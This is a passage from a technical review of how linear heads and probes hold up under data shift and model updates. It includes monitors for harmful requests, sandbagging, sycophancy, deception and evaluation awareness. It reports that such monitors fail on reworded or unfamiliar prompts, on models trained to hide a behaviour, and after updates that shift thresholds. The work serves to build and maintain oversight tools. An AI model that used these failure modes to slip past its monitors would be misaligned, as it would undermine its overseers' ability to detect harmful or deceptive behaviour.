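| Method | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| New head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

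Fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than a new head alone on familiar data and 6.9 points lower on shifted data. Three of the ten shifts account for most of that loss. The largest loss was on the shift from sketches, where fine-tuning reached 55.5% and the new head 79.7%. Fine-tuning was better on the two test sets designed to resemble the training data most closely, by 9.6 points on one. It was also more accurate on both familiar and shifted data when Kumar and colleagues started from a network with poorer features.

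The measured feature changes only partly fit the theory. In one experiment, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar images move more, but the measured difference is small. Fitting the head before fine-tuning had a much clearer effect, reducing both movements to about a twentieth of their size.

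### Fitting the head first

Fitting the head before fine-tuning the whole model takes little extra computation. It protects the features because the gradient that reaches them contains the factor p − y, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels, which is small once the head predicts well. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) adds that the head's weights grow during the first step, and that larger weights also keep later changes to the features small.

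Small changes help only if the features are already good. In *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) stopped fitting the head at different points before fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives the final test accuracy for three of their combinations.

| Pretraining and new task | Head not fitted first | Head fitted for 200 passes | Best stopping point |
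|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels, then flowers | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet with labels, then ten everyday categories | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), then flowers | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |

In the last row, fitting the head thoroughly lowered the result by almost 17 points compared with not fitting it at all. Ren and colleagues explain their results by the error that remains when fine-tuning starts. If the head already fits the training labels, there is little error left to change the features. This can't fully explain the last row, where the fitted head got only 7% of the training images right and so left a large error. Stopping the head's training early gave the best result in all ten of their combinations, partly because they chose the stopping point by validation accuracy from a range that included no fitting at all.

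Other work found that fitting the head first doesn't reliably protect accuracy on shifted data. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) applied this method to CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions. The method reduced the changes to the features, but accuracy on shifted images was no better than with other methods. Contrary to the theory, the features of shifted images also changed about as much as those of familiar ones. CLIP can produce a usable head from the category names, so fine-tuning doesn't have to start from a random one.

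A second difficulty arises when the task requires a feature the network lacks. According to *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), a head fitted to the old features then gives those features the wrong weights, even with unlimited data. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning from this head distorted the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. As an alternative, the paper studies training all the layers from the start, with smaller steps in the inner ones.

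### More computation without retraining

Some decisions depend on intermediate results that a single pass doesn't compute. Letting a model write out its reasoning changes no parameters, but the state at the end of the reasoning may hold information that no head could have recovered from the state at the end of the prompt. Written reasoning can therefore change the representation without retraining the model. On the logic questions, it helped Qwen3-0.6B more than anything else tried.

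Chen and colleagues compared models' immediate answers with their answers after reasoning, without training the models further. On questions about dates and numerical comparisons, three models were right 56 to 66% of the time when they answered immediately and 98 to 100% of the time after reasoning. Reasoning made little difference on questions that mainly required factual knowledge. On a dataset about what a speaker is committed to, it lowered accuracy by 16 points, mostly because the model drew too few of the ordinary inferences from what people say.

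Training can transfer a little of this extra computation to the single pass. Chen and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ordinary labelled data and its own reasoned answers to 10,331 questions. Its accuracy without reasoning on two sets of new decisions rose from 89.1% and 87.5% to 90.3% and 89.1%. Before training, the model had reached 96.9% and 96.8% with reasoning, so training closed only about a sixth of the gap. When the training answers to the same questions came from the model without reasoning, accuracy didn't improve on either set (89.0% and 86.7%).

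However, reasoning is slow. With Gemma 4 31B, a decision took 7.4 seconds with reasoning and 0.04 seconds without it. Chen and colleagues therefore used the margin between the two highest-scoring options to decide when to reason. They kept their trained model's immediate answer if the margin was large and otherwise passed the question to the original model for reasoning. On development data, this typically recovered 92% of the accuracy advantage of reasoning while generating 27 to 58% as many tokens as reasoning on every question.

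## Does a corrected readout keep working when the data or the model change?

A new head is fitted using examples from particular sources and one version of the network, and both can change once the head is in use. Even if the network stays the same, high V-information doesn't guarantee that the head will keep working, because the best head for one distribution of inputs and labels can be a poor one for another.

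### Two features that agree in training

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first, z₁, is +1 for YES cases and −1 for NO cases, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second, z₂, follows the same rule with independent noise, but it is only correlated with the label, as water is with ducks. A head that outputs YES when z₁ is positive is right 84% of the time, as is one that uses z₂ instead. The best linear head adds the two numbers and is right 92% of the time.

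Later the data change. In one case, z₂ centres on +1 or −1 at random, and in another it centres on the value opposite to the label.

| Head | Training data | z₂ unrelated to the label | z₂ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| z₂ | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| z₁ + z₂ | 92% | 71% | 50% |
| Best linear head for the new data | 92% | 84% | 92% |

Nothing in the training data favours z₁ over z₂. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the sum is the best head for them. A head restricted to z₁ scores 8 points lower than the sum in training but 13 points higher once z₂ is unrelated to the label. So the monotonicity of V-information, by which the best head in a larger family is never worse, holds only while the distribution stays the same.

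Refitting the head on new data shows how much of a loss comes from the old head:

old score − frozen score = (old score − refitted score) + (refitted score − frozen score)

The old score is measured before the change, and a *frozen* head keeps its weights and threshold afterwards. The first bracket is the loss that no refitting can undo, and the second is the loss from using an outdated head. When z₂ becomes unrelated to the label, the first bracket accounts for 8 of the 21 lost points and the second for 13. When z₂'s relation to the label reverses, all 42 lost points belong to the second bracket, because the new head z₁ − z₂ is as accurate as the old one was before the change. The split works only with enough new labels, since a poorly fitted new head makes the first bracket too large.

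### When the text changes

Probes for harmful requests often rely on something like z₂. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted classifiers to the final states of seven language models, using ordinary instructions and harmful questions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but flagged only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. One classifier for Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests in one collection and 5.4% of the harmless ones in another, so lowering its threshold would probably not have been enough.

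The researchers then replaced the harmful content while keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o rephrased the requests, the classifiers correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. The classifiers had evidently learned the wording of the harmful questions more than their content.

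*The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were missing from the prompts. The activations still separated the two classes, but the old direction ranked them in reverse, so flipping the sign of the score would repair the ranking, as with Qwen3-4B's lettered answers.

For other behaviours, the text can reveal the answer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 study, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out revealing text, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUC by 8 to 38 points. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and the AUC for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to chance. Format can be a similar cue.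 *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test respond mostly to the layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts.

Testing whether the representation itself gets worse on unfamiliar text requires refitting the probes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this for true and false statements in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered the words to match Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated them into French or Spanish. They trained and tested each probe on statements altered in the same way. In total, they fitted more than 2,000 probes to ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement was.

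For Llama 3.1 8B and simple facts, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original statements and did worse as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the nonlinear probe and −0.64 for the model's own true-or-false answers. On exam questions, the nonlinear probe's slope was −1.76. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, so the slopes show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

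An outdated head can't explain the decline, because each probe was trained on altered statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth is brittle. But typos can remove information from a statement, and translation software makes mistakes, so part of the loss may have happened before the model read anything. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones, but negation hardly affected nonlinear probes trained on negated statements, so in that case the problem was the outdated head.

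Deception probes gave a similar result. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted linear probes to Llama 3.1 8B's responses in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They also kept the first 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.

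| Probe | AUC, insider trading report | AUC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to role-playing, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Fitted to role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Fitted to role-playing, components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted to the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the information was linearly decodable from the 100 components, so the first probe failed mainly because of its direction. In the third row, the weights were still fitted to the role-playing data alone, and the new labels only helped choose about 15 components. A smaller family of heads did better on the new data, just as z₁ alone did in the constructed example.

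The probe in the second row needs no labels from the new data. A language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. This probe used the 19 components that got the top rating twice. It closed 78% of the gap to the third row for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. On a third test the original probe already had an AUC of 0.874, which left little to gain. All the results come from one layer of one model and one source of training data.

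### Why thresholds fail first when the model changes

Replacing a network with a newer version changes the representation of every input. If all scores rise by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but more cases cross the threshold.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested whether linear probes for harmful prompts keep working after a model is updated. Shire and Kim set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to a later public version of the model. That share at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

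The false-positive rate rose most when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. The probe then flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts instead of 1.01%, while its AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. A low false-positive rate is sensitive to shifts in the scores because the threshold lies far out in the tail. If harmless scores are normally distributed, 1% of them exceed a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and 15% exceed it if every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations.

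The spread of the scores matters too. By shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new average and standard deviation, Shire and Kim predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Matching only the average achieved that accuracy in 46 cases.

The threshold can be reset without new labels by rescoring stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,000 prompts in nine comparisons, and in all nine the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. After the Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts detected with the old threshold rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. With the new threshold it was 35.1%, so the apparent improvement came entirely from flagging more prompts of every kind.

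### How far can the direction turn?

An update can also rotate the direction that separates two classes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 450 prompts from XSTest. Safe and unsafe requests in XSTest share alarming words, as in "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a distilled model trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

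The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a second collection of prompts.

Geometry explains much of this. Suppose both classes scatter equally in all directions and their centres are d′ standard deviations apart. Along a direction at an angle θ to the line between the centres, they are d′·cos θ apart. For the distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, the frozen probe's angle was 35.1 degrees, which leaves 82% of the separation. A refitted probe had an AUC of 0.930, so the formula predicts 0.886 for the frozen one, and its actual AUC was 0.897. Across all eight successors, refitting would have raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.033.

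Changing the data hurt the probes' performance far more than changing the model did. On the base models, the probes' AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, where a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and 38 to 68% on the distilled models. Tsatsos also tried a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Thresholds for the logic questions had likewise failed to transfer between phrasings.

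Other updates affected the ranking more. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes for four properties, including harmfulness and the presence of personal data, on two models. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. Retraining the probe on the updated model, which Duan did in 42 cases, recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Nearly all the loss therefore came from a change in the direction that encodes the property, not from lost information.

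Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old head v to A·h, where h is a new activation. If A is linear, this is a new linear head, because v·(Ah) = (Aᵀv)·h. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed one, although Duan used a lenient standard that required only recovering half of the lost AUC or reaching an AUC above 0.70.

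The threshold may still be wrong after such a repair. Shire and Kim fitted maps of this kind by ridge regression, and the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 of their comparisons. When they restricted the maps to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13.

### Frozen and refitted heads after fine-tuning

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The training data were harmless, such as general instructions or school mathematics, but 84 of the versions had a rate of compliance with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's.

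The researchers probed for harmfulness at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and marks the start of the model's reply. They measured the separation d′ between harmful and harmless requests as a share of its value before fine-tuning, and the table gives the medians.

| Probe | Request, refusals weakened | Template, refusals weakened | Template, refusals kept |
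|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

At the request, the frozen probe worked as well as before. At the template, it lost 0.62 of the original separation in cases where refusals had weakened. Refitting the linear probe recovered 0.29 of the original separation, so slightly less than half the loss came from a moved direction. The remaining 0.33 may be gone, or it may be in a nonlinear form. The frozen nonlinear probe can't distinguish these possibilities because it was outdated too. A refitted nonlinear probe would be a better test.

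The separation can shrink without causing many wrong decisions. At the template, the frozen linear probe's AUC was still at least 0.981 in every version, but with its old threshold it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests where refusals had weakened. A new threshold would fix most of these errors. Moving the probe to the request would avoid them, since the old threshold missed at most 3% there. These results are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even before fine-tuning, and where refusals had weakened, the separation at the request fell to 0.84 of its original value.

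The token position a probe reads may also help explain why Duan found larger losses than Tsatsos or Shire and Kim. Duan's probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, while the others averaged over several tokens. Laubrock also found that probes over the text survived post-training better than probes at the last position.

The first stage of post-training seems to change probe directions the most. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes across the training stages of two Olmo models. The cosine between the base model's probe direction and the later ones was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, while any two later directions had a cosine of at least 0.998. In a related model, OLMo 2 7B, the false-positive rate that Shire and Kim measured rose almost sixfold at the first stage and by about 5% at each of the next two, although the first stage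 also changed the prompt format. For the same model, Ravulapalli and Chadha report that the accuracy of refitted probes for a task described in the prompt rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at the first stage and then levelled off. Keeping an old head could therefore miss an improvement in the representation.

Models from different families don't share a coordinate system, so a head trained on one can't be used on another without a map between their activations. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) fits such maps with unlabelled neutral text for six models from four families. Probes based on the difference between class averages transferred best. A closer match between two models' activations didn't guarantee better transfer.

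### What to estimate again

If only the model has changed, the old labels are still correct, so one can run the old examples through the new network and refit the head. This takes some computation but no new labelling. If the data have changed, the old labels don't show which features still work, so the new head needs labelled examples from the new source. Retraining the whole network on the old data does not remove this need, because fine-tuning can lose more accuracy on unfamiliar data than fitting a new head does.

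In the table, the whole head includes the choice of layer, position and type of head as well as the direction and threshold.

| Change | What to estimate again | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Threshold, after checking the AUC | Stored examples |
| Later release or later post-training stage | Threshold, and the direction if the AUC has fallen | Stored harmless examples, and old labelled ones for the AUC |
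| Fine-tuning, or a base model replaced by its chat version | Threshold and direction | Old labelled examples, or unlabelled prompts for a map and harmless ones for the threshold |
| Different model family | Whole head | Old labelled examples |
| New wording, format or source of data | Whole head | New labelled examples |

The threshold takes the least effort to check. If the target false-positive rate is 1%, about 10 of 1,000 harmless examples should score above the threshold, give or take 3. That sample is large enough to detect a doubling of the rate to 2%, but not a rise to 1.25%.
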